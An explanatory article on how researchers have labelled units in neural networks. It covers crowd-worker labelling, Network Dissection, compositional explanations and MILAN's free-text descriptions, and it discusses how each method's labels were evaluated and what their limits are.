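# Network Dissection, MILAN and the origins of neuron explanations written by language models

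## What a unit is, and how researchers labelled units by hand

An artificial neural network computes its answer through thousands or millions of intermediate variables, called units or neurons. Training determines what each unit responds to, and no programmer assigns it a meaning. People used to label units by eye, one at a time, and three later methods automated this work. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched each unit of an image-recognition network to a fixed list of concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a free-text description of each unit in an image network. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, May 2023) extended free-text labelling to language models, using GPT-4 to write and score an explanation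 for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL.

### One unit in a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues open their paper with a unit that responds to table lamps. The unit belongs to a version of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, trained to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. The training photographs had only scene labels, so the network was not explicitly trained to detect lamps.

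The lamp unit is number 13 of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer, conv5. A convolutional unit is a small filter that slides across the output of the previous layer and computes a number, called its activation, at each position. The unit "fires" where its activation is high. Conv5 has 13 by 13 positions, so each photograph produces a grid of 169 activations for the unit, called its activation map. In a picture of a bedroom with a lamp on the side table, the map should have high values around the lamp and low values over the bed and walls. Stretching the map to the size of the photograph shows which part of the picture makes the unit fire. A unit in a language model has one activation for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

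One photograph is weak evidence of what a unit responds to, because a photograph of a lamp may also show a curtain. Researchers run a large collection of images through the network and keep the unit's exemplars, which are the images, or regions of images, that activate it most. Hernandez and colleagues write this set as E = {x : f(x) > η}, where f(x) is the unit's activation on input x and η is a threshold that few inputs exceed. If nearly all the exemplars show lampshades, "lamp" is the obvious label.

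### Labels from crowd workers

The lamp unit comes from an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). The team compared two existing networks that shared the AlexNet design to find out what each network's units had learned to respond to. One network had been trained on 2.4 million photographs of scenes, and the other on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object.

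They began by working out which part of each exemplar mattered. In theory, a unit in pool5, the layer that condenses the output of conv5, depends on a patch of the image 195 pixels wide. The team covered each exemplar with a random patch, 11 pixels square, in about 5,000 places and recorded how much the activation changed each time. A large change meant that the hidden pixels were important. When the team averaged the results over each unit's exemplars, the important region for units in the scene network's pool5 was only about 72 pixels wide. They used these regions to crop each exemplar to the relevant part.

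Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw the top 60 of these cut-down images for a unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the team added three images with strongly negative activations, which workers had to mark as wrong before they could submit the task.

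The share of images that fitted the theme is the unit's precision. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. Among those, early layers had more units for colours and simple patterns, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. Pool5 of the scene network had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 that each responded to a particular type of lamp. Of its 256 units, 115 did not detect objects. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how often the object was the most useful one for recognising a kind of scene (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a large set of scene photographs (0.54).

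Precision is a lenient measure, though. The worker who proposed the label also judged it, on images selected because they made the unit fire. A unit that responds to every lamp and a unit that responds to one lamp in ten can both reach 100%. Bau and colleagues later showed other raters 15 exemplars per unit and asked whether the hand-written label described most of them. The raters agreed for 194 of the 256 units in conv5 but for only 57 of 96 in the first layer, where the patterns are harder to put into words. Zhou and colleagues tested pool5 more strictly. They treated its units as object detectors on 8,220 scene photographs in which every object was already outlined, and measured how well the firing regions coincided with the outlines. The workers' free wording first had to be translated by hand into the object names used in the photograph collection.

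### Feature visualisation and the Distill studies

Photographs also show several things together, so exemplars may share something that has no influence on the unit. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) avoided this problem by generating images instead of searching for them. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the unit fire more. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, comparing the generated images with exemplars did not settle whether the unit responded to baseballs or to stripes.

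Without constraints, the technique produces high-frequency noise that resembles no photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints, but a strong constraint makes it hard to tell what in the image came from the network and what came from the constraint. The technique also tends to show a single extreme case, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. For one GoogLeNet unit, the images showed cats, foxes and cars.

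A unit like this, which responds to several unrelated things, is polysemantic. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found that the same unit fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which had no subtle feature in common. No single concept is a correct label for it, and a label based on a few exemplars may cover only one of its meanings. Polysemantic units also make it harder to work out how units combine, which is the step after labelling. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

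*Zoom In* opened a series in the online journal Distill, in which a group at OpenAI studied a few units closely. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten InceptionV1 units that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. For one of them, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups, from clear curves to curves facing the wrong way, without seeing the activations. The images came from the unit's whole range of activations. Many of those that activated it most strongly were clocks, so someone who saw only those might have called it a clock detector. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's average output. The team attributed much of the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, because after hundreds of curves Cammarata had trouble telling faint ones from afterimages.

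They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average. A sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), reports one of the hardest tests that any label in this literature has passed. The group set the weights of a small network by hand, using only their account of how curve detection works, and got units that behaved approximately like the learned ones.

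In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Some of its units respond to the same subject in different forms. A "Spider-Man" unit fires for the costume, for comic-book drawings and for a picture of the word "spider". The team checked a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic, with 6% still unexplained. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

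Goh and colleagues chose their labels after looking at hundreds of images and other stimuli per unit. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they sorted about 650 images by hand. More than 90% of the images that produced activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him, but at lower activations the unit also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. The label "Trump" is therefore more accurate for the unit's strongest activations than for its weaker ones.

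### Why hand labelling does not scale

The curve team, Cammarata and colleagues, expected to spend a week on their ten units and spent months. They write that they understood the basics at first glance and that the months went into the details, so checking a guess takes much longer than making one. But even quick guesses add up. One worker going once through the 256 units of pool5, at 60 images each, has to look at 15,360 images. Hernandez and colleagues paid for three descriptions each of 20,000 units to train a program that would do the job instead. The labels also don't carry over to a newly trained network, because its units are new and its unit 13 may have nothing to do with lamps.

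OpenAI said it developed its 2023 method because manual inspection is hard to apply to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, who had done some of the earlier manual inspection, co-wrote the 2023 paper. Bills and colleagues credit Cammarata with the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons.

### Whether single units are the right thing to label

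All this work assumes that a single unit is a sensible thing to describe. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already questioned that assumption in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The activations of a layer on an image x form a list of numbers, φ(x), with one entry per unit. The top exemplar of unit i is the image that maximises ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is a list with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else, so the product equals that unit's activation. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random list v. The product ⟨φ(x), v⟩ mixes all the units in random proportions, and one can find the top images for the mixture in the same way.

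They did this with a network for handwritten digits and with AlexNet. The top images for random mixtures seemed to belong together as well as those for single units did. The top images for one mixture were digits with a straight upper stroke or a round lower one. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole, not in the individual units. If that is right, calling unit 13 a lamp unit reflects an arbitrary choice of axis, and researchers could have labelled almost any mixture of units just as well.

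The evidence for this was thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged rows of top images by eye and did not count how often a direction made sense. They also conceded that this kind of analysis does not explain behaviour on other inputs. People easily find a theme in ten pictures, even when it fits the rest of the dataset less well. For example, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) includes a mixture of units that matches heads less well over the whole dataset than its top images suggest. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than single units do. A rotation experiment by Bau and colleagues also favoured single units.

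Even a complete set of unit labels could still miss some of what a network represents. CLIP can often recognize that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI reported that its researchers could not find a San Francisco unit. They suspected that the information is in a direction or some more complex structure.

Activations don't show whether the network uses what a unit responds to, so researchers test this with ablation. They switch a unit off, or replace its value, and see how the network's output changes. If setting all 169 activations of the lamp unit to zero makes the network worse at recognising bedrooms, the unit was helping. If nothing changes, the label "lamp" may be accurate but explain little about how the network classifies scenes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) uses ablation to study how much one unit contributes to classification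 and which properties of a unit predict its contribution.

Labelling a unit by its effects can also give a different result from labelling it by its exemplars. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, a later study, describes units by their effects on CLIP's output and finds that each corresponds to several concepts, often unrelated ones such as ships and cars. Goh and colleagues, by contrast, found 76% of units interpretable, though the two studies may not have examined the same units.

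### Three choices

Anyone who labels units, by hand or by program, has to decide what evidence to use, which labels to allow, and how to test each label.

Researchers can base a unit's label on its top exemplars alone (the inputs that activate it most), on inputs from across its activation range, on synthetic images, or on the effects of ablating it. Top exemplars take the least effort to collect, but a curve detector can be mistaken for a clock detector from those alone.

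The workers in the 2014 study could write labels in their own words. This allowed answers such as "horizontal lines", but someone later had to reconcile the different wordings. A fixed list makes labels easy to count and compare, although a unit whose concept is missing from the list will get a poor label or none.

Tests of a label differ most in which inputs they cover. Asking a person whether "lamp" fits the exemplars doesn't reveal whether other lamps fail to activate the unit. A harder test uses the label to predict where the unit will activate on inputs that weren't used to choose the label, then compares the prediction with the actual activations.

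## Network Dissection (2017): matching units to a fixed list of concepts

Network Dissection labels a unit by comparing the pixels where it fires with the pixels already marked as lamp, dog, wood and so on. The concept with the best overlap becomes the unit's label. Bau and colleagues designed the method both to name units and to compare networks by counting how many different concepts a layer's units match.

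### Broden

The marked images come from Broden (the "broadly and densely labeled dataset"), which the team assembled from the existing datasets ADE, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part, OpenSurfaces and the Describable Textures Dataset. It has six kinds of concept: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels cover a whole image, while the others apply to individual pixels. Every pixel also has one of eleven common colour names, assigned automatically.

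The five collections used different wording, so the team merged synonyms. They also ignored positions such as "left" and "top" and dropped any label with fewer than 10 images, which left 1,197 concepts. A pixel that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" has the labels "cat" and "leg" in Broden, plus "black" if the cat is black. Scene labels have an average of 38 images each, compared with 59,250 for colours.

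### How a unit gets its label

The program first runs every Broden image through the network, with no training needed, and collects each unit's activation maps. For each unit, it finds the threshold T that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed across all positions in all images. A conv5 map in AlexNet has 169 positions, so a unit exceeds its threshold at less than one position per image on average.

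Next, the program enlarges each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between the original positions. The pixels with a value of at least T form the unit's mask for image x, written M(x). The pixels that carry a given concept form a second mask, L(x). The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together:

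IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The bars count pixels, and the sums run over all images in the dataset that have at least one label of the concept's kind. Other images are skipped because, for example, an image with no labeled materials can't show whether a unit responds to wood.

The program computes this score for all 1,197 concepts and keeps the concept with the highest score. If that score exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. The team found that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

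Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 pixels, "dog" covers 30,000, and the two share 2,000. Together they cover 38,000 pixels, so the IoU is 2,000/38,000, or about 0.05. The unit counts as a dog detector, although only a fifth of the pixels it fires on show dogs. If 10,000 pixels are 0.5% of the dataset, the dataset has 2 million pixels and dogs cover 1.5% of them. A unit unrelated to dogs would then fire on only about 150 dog pixels by chance, far fewer than 2,000.

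Scores are also low because the area where a unit fires and the area a concept covers often differ in size. Even if all 10,000 firing pixels lay on dogs, the IoU would be only 0.33. Bau and colleagues' project page shows a dog unit from ResNet, a very deep image classifier, with an IoU of 0.216.

The 0.5% threshold affects which label a unit gets. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal version of the paper, describes one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses, but with a looser threshold, the best match for both is "brown". The labels therefore apply mainly to a unit's strongest activations.

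### How people rated the labels

Bau and colleagues checked the program's labels with the same test they had used for the hand-written ones. The crowd workers did not know whether a person or the program had chosen the wording. The comparison covered only units with a hand-written label that other workers had already accepted.

In AlexNet's conv5, workers accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human ones. The units checked make up about three quarters of the layer, so the check confirmed the program's label for just over half of it. Workers accepted only 39% of the program's labels for texture units in conv5, compared with 75% for object units. In conv1, the first layer, they accepted 37% of the program's labels and 82% of the human ones. Workers saw only top exemplars, so this check is lenient in the same way as the 2014 study's precision score.

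### The rotation experiment

Labelling single units makes most sense if they match concepts better than arbitrary mixtures of units do. Szegedy and colleagues had doubted that they do. Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in a layer's activation space match some concept, so single units do too but are not special. The second is that such matches are unusual and appear because training aligns concepts with individual units.

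Replacing the units with random mixtures of them can distinguish between the two hypotheses. The mixtures should match about as many concepts as the units did if the first is true, and fewer if the second is.

The team took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes. At each position, their activations form a list of 256 numbers, f(x). Multiplying this list by a random rotation matrix Q gives 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of the original ones. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose, Qᵀ, undoes it. If g is the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so a network that undoes the rotation before continuing gives the same outputs as the original.

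They then ran Network Dissection on the mixtures as if they were units. The number of unique detectors (distinct concepts that at least one unit matches) fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the amount of rotation. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the team repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number of unique detectors fell in both.

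A network can also learn to work with rotated activations directly. The team froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, once with the rotation and once without. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it.

These results are strong evidence against the first hypothesis. They also show that two networks can be equally accurate while one has far fewer interpretable units, so interpretability has to be measured separately from accuracy.

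But the experiment compares units only with random directions, and some carefully chosen directions might match concepts better than units do. Researchers now often search for such directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) studies these directions instead of units because units are often polysemantic, meaning that a single unit responds to several unrelated concepts.

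### Comparing networks

Bau and colleagues compared networks by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects in it.

The training task also affected which detectors appeared. Networks trained on images without human labels, for example by colouring black-and-white photographs or solving jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network, which received only black-and-white images, had almost no colour detectors. The team suggested that units come to represent whatever the task requires.

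Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations to speed up training, significantly reduced the number of detectors, although AlexNet's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. The team suspected, but did not test, that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes during training, with an effect like that of the random rotation. Starting training from different random values made little difference.

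The team concluded that deeper networks seem to allow greater interpretability. But the number of unique detectors also depends on how many units a layer has. ResNet's last convolutional layer has about 2,000, compared with 512 in VGG and 256 in AlexNet. When the team tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5, the number of unique detectors rose while accuracy stayed about the same. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* acknowledges that this count may favour large networks. Dividing it by the number of units puts VGG first instead of ResNet.

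### Are larger networks easier to interpret?

Later studies that directly tested how well people understand units found no benefit from size. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly. Participants then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

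The study covered 767 units in nine models of 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The nine included versions of ResNet and DenseNet, two designs that Network Dissection ranked above GoogLeNet by number of unique detectors.

Even the 80% came from an easy test, whose new images were the most extreme in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues drew those images from the 99th percentile of activations instead, scores dropped sharply. In a follow-up, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with an image-similarity model and scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

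Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the two-image test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which should have left participants guessing. Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a newer type of network. They apparently ruled out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 originally led by 83% to 80%, but subtracting these baselines puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The automated follow-up uses the same kind of choice, so it may share the problem.

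They avoid it in their own tests by asking people to point to where a feature fires in a new image or describe the feature in words. Four large general-purpose vision models scored lower in these tests than an ordinary classifier of the same size.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Network Dissection's ranking, because a large network can have more interpretable units in total even if they make up a smaller share of the network. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for neurons with matching activation patterns in independently trained models, including vision models of up to 5 billion parameters. The number of these shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about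 four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by about 60%.

The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest became less selective. For vision models, this result relies on GPT-5.4's judgement of whether each neuron's top 20 images had one feature in common. The study also used transformers rather than the convolutional networks of 2017. If the pattern also holds in convolutional networks, a larger network could match more of Broden's concepts while its average unit became harder to interpret.

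### Testing labels by ablation

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used ablation to test whether networks rely on the units that Network Dissection labels. It also changed the labelling method. It replaced the human pixel labels with a program that outlines objects, expanded the list to 1,825 concepts, and set the threshold to let through 1% of activations instead of 0.5%.

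One unit in VGG-16 matched "airplane" with an IoU of only 0.09. Yet on photographs from a different dataset, its highest activation in an image was enough to separate aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A unit with a low IoU can therefore still be a useful detector.

In the ablation experiment, the team set each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer to zero and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to chance. Accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene hardly changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the team kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.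 The other scenes followed the same pattern.

The labels fit ski resorts well, but the team chose these units by their effect on accuracy. The snow unit might matter because of something that usually appears with snow. A second experiment in the same paper, on a network that generates pictures of churches, tests the labels better because the team used them to choose the units. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels and left the buildings in place, with walls and windows appearing where trees had hidden them. Forcing 20 "door" units to fire added doors to buildings, but almost never to trees or the sky.

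### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each unit one concept, even if the unit responds to several. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the IoU score but allowed labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Its search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best, extends each with another concept, and repeats.

In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Some increase is to be expected, because the search for longer formulas also includes the shorter ones. But a single concept can also miss part of what a unit responds to. Unit 106, for example, seems to respond to sports fields in general, but Network Dissection labels it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula, which includes tennis courts, baseball fields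 and volleyball courts but excludes football fields, has an IoU of 0.17.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic. Telling the two apart took human judgement, since a formula can join related or unrelated things with OR. For example, one unit responds to vertical rails, but Broden has no label for these, so the unit's formula is a list of seemingly unrelated things, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

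They also applied the method to a language network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were properties of the sentence pair, such as whether a certain word appears in one of the sentences or how many words they share. The program compared the pairs that activated a unit with the pairs that had each property. Many units matched crude rules. For example, one unit responded when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not the second, and it pushed the network towards answering "contradiction".

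In the image network, units with a higher IoU tended to be active when the network was right (a correlation of 0.31). In the language network, the correlation was −0.60. Mu and Andreas explain that simple rules about words are too crude for the language task, so a unit that closely matches one probably reflects a shortcut that leads to mistakes. Whether a high IoU is a good sign therefore depends on which concepts are in the list.

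### Concepts missing from the list

Bau and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that a unit will score as uninterpretable if it detects a concept absent from Broden, even if the concept is clear to a person. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* gives the corner of a room as an example. A concept can also be too specific for the list. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would overlap with a small part of the regions labeled "chair" and might fall below the cutoff.

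Researchers can make the list longer or easier to change. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human annotations with model-generated ones, so users can add concepts without marking pixels by hand. But the program still builds every label from the concepts in its list.

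## MILAN (2022): describing units in free text

One unit in a scene classifier fires on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass alone. Network Dissection could label it "grass" or "animal", and either label would be partly wrong. The formula "grass AND animal" doesn't work either, because it covers only pixels marked as both, and the unit fires on the grass beside the animal. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* uses this unit to show why MILAN ("mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons") writes its descriptions instead of picking them from a list.

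### How MILAN chooses a description

MILAN represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most strongly. A mask on each image marks the region where the activation is in the unit's top 1%. Two neural networks then estimate two probabilities.

The first is p(d | E), the probability that a person who saw the exemplars E would write the description d. An image-captioning model, adapted to describe what 15 image regions have in common, estimates this probability. An existing image classifier turns the masked part of each exemplar into a list of numbers, using early layers for details such as colour and later ones for objects and scenes. The captioning model then writes a description word by word, drawing on all 15 lists.

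The second is p(d), the probability that a person would write d regardless of the unit. A language model trained on the text of human descriptions, without the images, estimates this probability.

Ordinary captioning picks the description with the highest p(d | E), which tends to be a phrase that suits many units. MILAN looks for a description that the exemplars make much more likely than it usually is. The measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

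pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Subtracting all of log p(d) has a side effect. It penalises common words such as "the", so the winning descriptions are often ungrammatical. Hernandez and colleagues therefore gave the second term a weight of 0.2:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The program can't score every possible sentence, so it first runs a beam search, which builds descriptions one word at a time and keeps the 50 most probable under p(d | E). It then ranks the final 50 by the weighted score.

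Here is an invented example for the grass unit, with natural logarithms:

| Description | log p, given the exemplars | log p, in general | PMI | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| grass around animals | −2.4 | −9.0 | 6.6 | −0.6 |
| grass animal beside grass | −6.0 | −15.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |

Plain captioning picks "animals", which has a probability of about 14% given the exemplars. But "animals" has a probability of 8% regardless of the unit, so the exemplars make it less than twice as likely. They raise the probability of "grass around animals" from about 1 in 8,000 to 9%, a more than 700-fold increase. Full PMI would pick the garbled third description, and the weighted score picks the second.

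The score favors wording that is rare among descriptions of units. It doesn't check whether the unit stays inactive on grass without animals, because MILAN uses only the exemplars. Network Dissection's IoU score does include such a check.

### The training data

Both networks need human descriptions of units as training data. Existing caption collections describe the whole scene in a single image, so the team built a new dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, which covers about 20,000 units from seven models. Four are classifiers: an AlexNet and a ResNet152 trained to recognize objects, and another of each trained to recognize scenes. Two are versions of BigGAN, which generates images, and the last is DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images.

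For each unit, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each described the exemplars in one sentence. Workers earned 8 cents per description, just under $5,000 in total. They often noticed the same thing but worded it differently. For one ResNet unit, they wrote "objects that are in pairs", "the edge of two round things next to each other" and "two of the same object next to each other".

### Agreement with human descriptions

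The team tested MILAN by training it on all but one of the networks, then comparing its descriptions of the remaining network's units with those written by people. They measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to match words by meaning rather than exact spelling.

On four held-out classifiers, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, plain captioning 0.27 to 0.34, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and compositional formulas 0.01 to 0.03. MILAN's weighted scoring improved on plain captioning for every network, by 0.01 to 0.08. The compositional formulas scored low partly because they came from a smaller vocabulary. The test also favours MILAN because it learned to write like the crowd workers, while the older methods produce single concepts or logical formulas.

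The scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The workers' descriptions of the same unit agreed with each other less (0.17 to 0.27) than with MILAN's. This doesn't mean MILAN describes units better than a person does. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers, and used about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600. Short, typical phrases may match many people's wording moderately well. As an extreme case, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* that labelling every unit "depictions" scores better on MILANNOTATIONS than any real labelling method they compared.

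The team also tested MILAN on kinds of network missing from its training data. When trained only on convolutional networks, it scored 0.34 on the vision transformer. When trained on classifiers, it also scored 0.34 on image generators, well below the 0.49 and 0.52 it reached on generators when the training data included other units from the same network. When trained on generators, it scored 0.27 on classifiers.

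Some of MILAN's failures are easy to recognise. It described a unit that responds to brass instruments and other things as "noodle dishes", and a unit that people described as "sea life" as "similar color patterns". It labelled a unit that responds to crowds "athletes", describing the surroundings instead of the masked region. For a polysemantic unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it mentioned only one of the two.

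Hernandez and colleagues describe these experiments mainly as a sanity check. They think the real test of a labelling tool is whether people can do something useful with it, and they tried three uses.

### Ablating units by the wording of their labels

The first use was to find out which kinds of unit matter most to a network's accuracy. The team labelled every unit in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, and ranked the units in seven ways, such as by the number of nouns or adjectives in the label, its length, or how much its words differed in meaning. They removed units from the top of each ranking, 2% at a time, and measured accuracy after each step. For comparison, they removed units in five random orders.

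Accuracy fell faster than in the random orders when the researchers first removed units whose labels had many adjectives or prepositions, such as "long, thin objects". It fell more slowly when they first removed units whose labels combined dissimilar words. Units with many adjectives in their labels were most common in early layers, and those with dissimilar words were most common in late ones. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so a unit's position may account for part of the difference.

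Labels that combined dissimilar words also pointed to a weakness in the network. The label for one unit in a late layer mentioned both animals and vehicles, and the unit strongly influenced the network's predictions of "amphibian" and "jeep". When the team pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the picture as "amphibian".

### Finding face units in models trained on blurred faces

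The second use was an audit. To protect privacy, other researchers had released a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, along with 12 models trained on it. Hernandez and colleagues labelled units in these models and in their counterparts trained on ordinary ImageNet. They searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected the matching units by hand.

They found 213 units selective for human faces in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred faces. Blurring reduced the number by a third, but many units still fired on unblurred faces. A few responded more to women's faces or to Asian faces, though not exclusively.

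The manual check removed false matches, but it couldn't recover face units that MILAN had labelled as something else, so both counts may be too low. The counts also don't show whether the models use these units to classify images.

### Deleting text units

For the third use, the team tested whether labels can help repair a network. They trained a new ResNet18 on 10 kinds of object, with 1,000 images of each. Half the training images had the correct name written in the top-left corner, so the network could learn to read the caption instead of recognising the object. In the test images, the caption was a random name, so it was usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8% on these images and 69.9% on images without misleading captions.

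MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. The team ranked these 300 by how much accuracy on ordinary validation images fell when they removed each one alone, then deleted them in turn, starting with the least important. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points, a little under half of the gap. The labels did help to find the right units, since the gain was less than 1 point when the team applied the same ranking to all units, whatever their labels.

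The figure of 4.9 is optimistic because the team chose how many units to delete based on accuracy on the misleading images. Someone repairing a real network might not have such images. If the team had used only the validation images, which resemble the training data, it would have stopped at 8 units and gained 3.1 points.

Hernandez and colleagues warn that MILAN's descriptions are "partial" and potentially "noisy". A second network generates them. This network is itself a black box, was trained on human descriptions that may contain mistakes, and may behave unpredictably on images far from its training data. They recommend using MILAN to supplement expert review, not replace it.

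### CoSy: drawing what the label describes

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) tested MILAN's labels, among others. They used an image generator to make images of the concept in a unit's label, and compared the unit's activations on those images with its activations on ordinary photographs.

Their main measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen drawn image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph. A useless label should score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. They checked the measure on output units, whose correct labels are known because each unit stands for one class. The correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, and random ones scored 0.44 to 0.49.

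They then labelled 50 units near the end of each of six networks. MILAN's average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, so its labels were often little better than random. Two methods that choose labels from lists did much better. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to find the concept whose presence in images best matches a unit's activations, scored 0.78 to 0.95 with a list built from 20,000 common English words and the dataset's labels. INVERT, which picks the dataset label whose images a unit best separates from the other images, scored 0.73 to 0.96.

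Some of MILAN's low scores may be due to the generator, because MILAN often produced vague labels, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", that are difficult to draw. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a label should be clear enough for a person to understand. A vague label could be true of a unit but of little use to someone who wants to know when the unit fires.

### From a trained captioner to general-purpose models

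MILAN needed its own training data because no available model could describe a set of image regions well. Later methods use general-purpose models instead. Bai and colleagues' Describe-and-Dissect first uses an existing model to caption each exemplar. GPT-3.5 Turbo then summarises the captions into five candidate labels, and an image generator draws ten pictures of each. The method picks the final label mainly by how strongly these pictures activate the unit, so unlike MILAN it tests its candidates on new images. In a crowdsourced comparison with MILAN and other methods, people chose Describe-and-Dissect's label as the best more than twice as often as the strongest competitor's.

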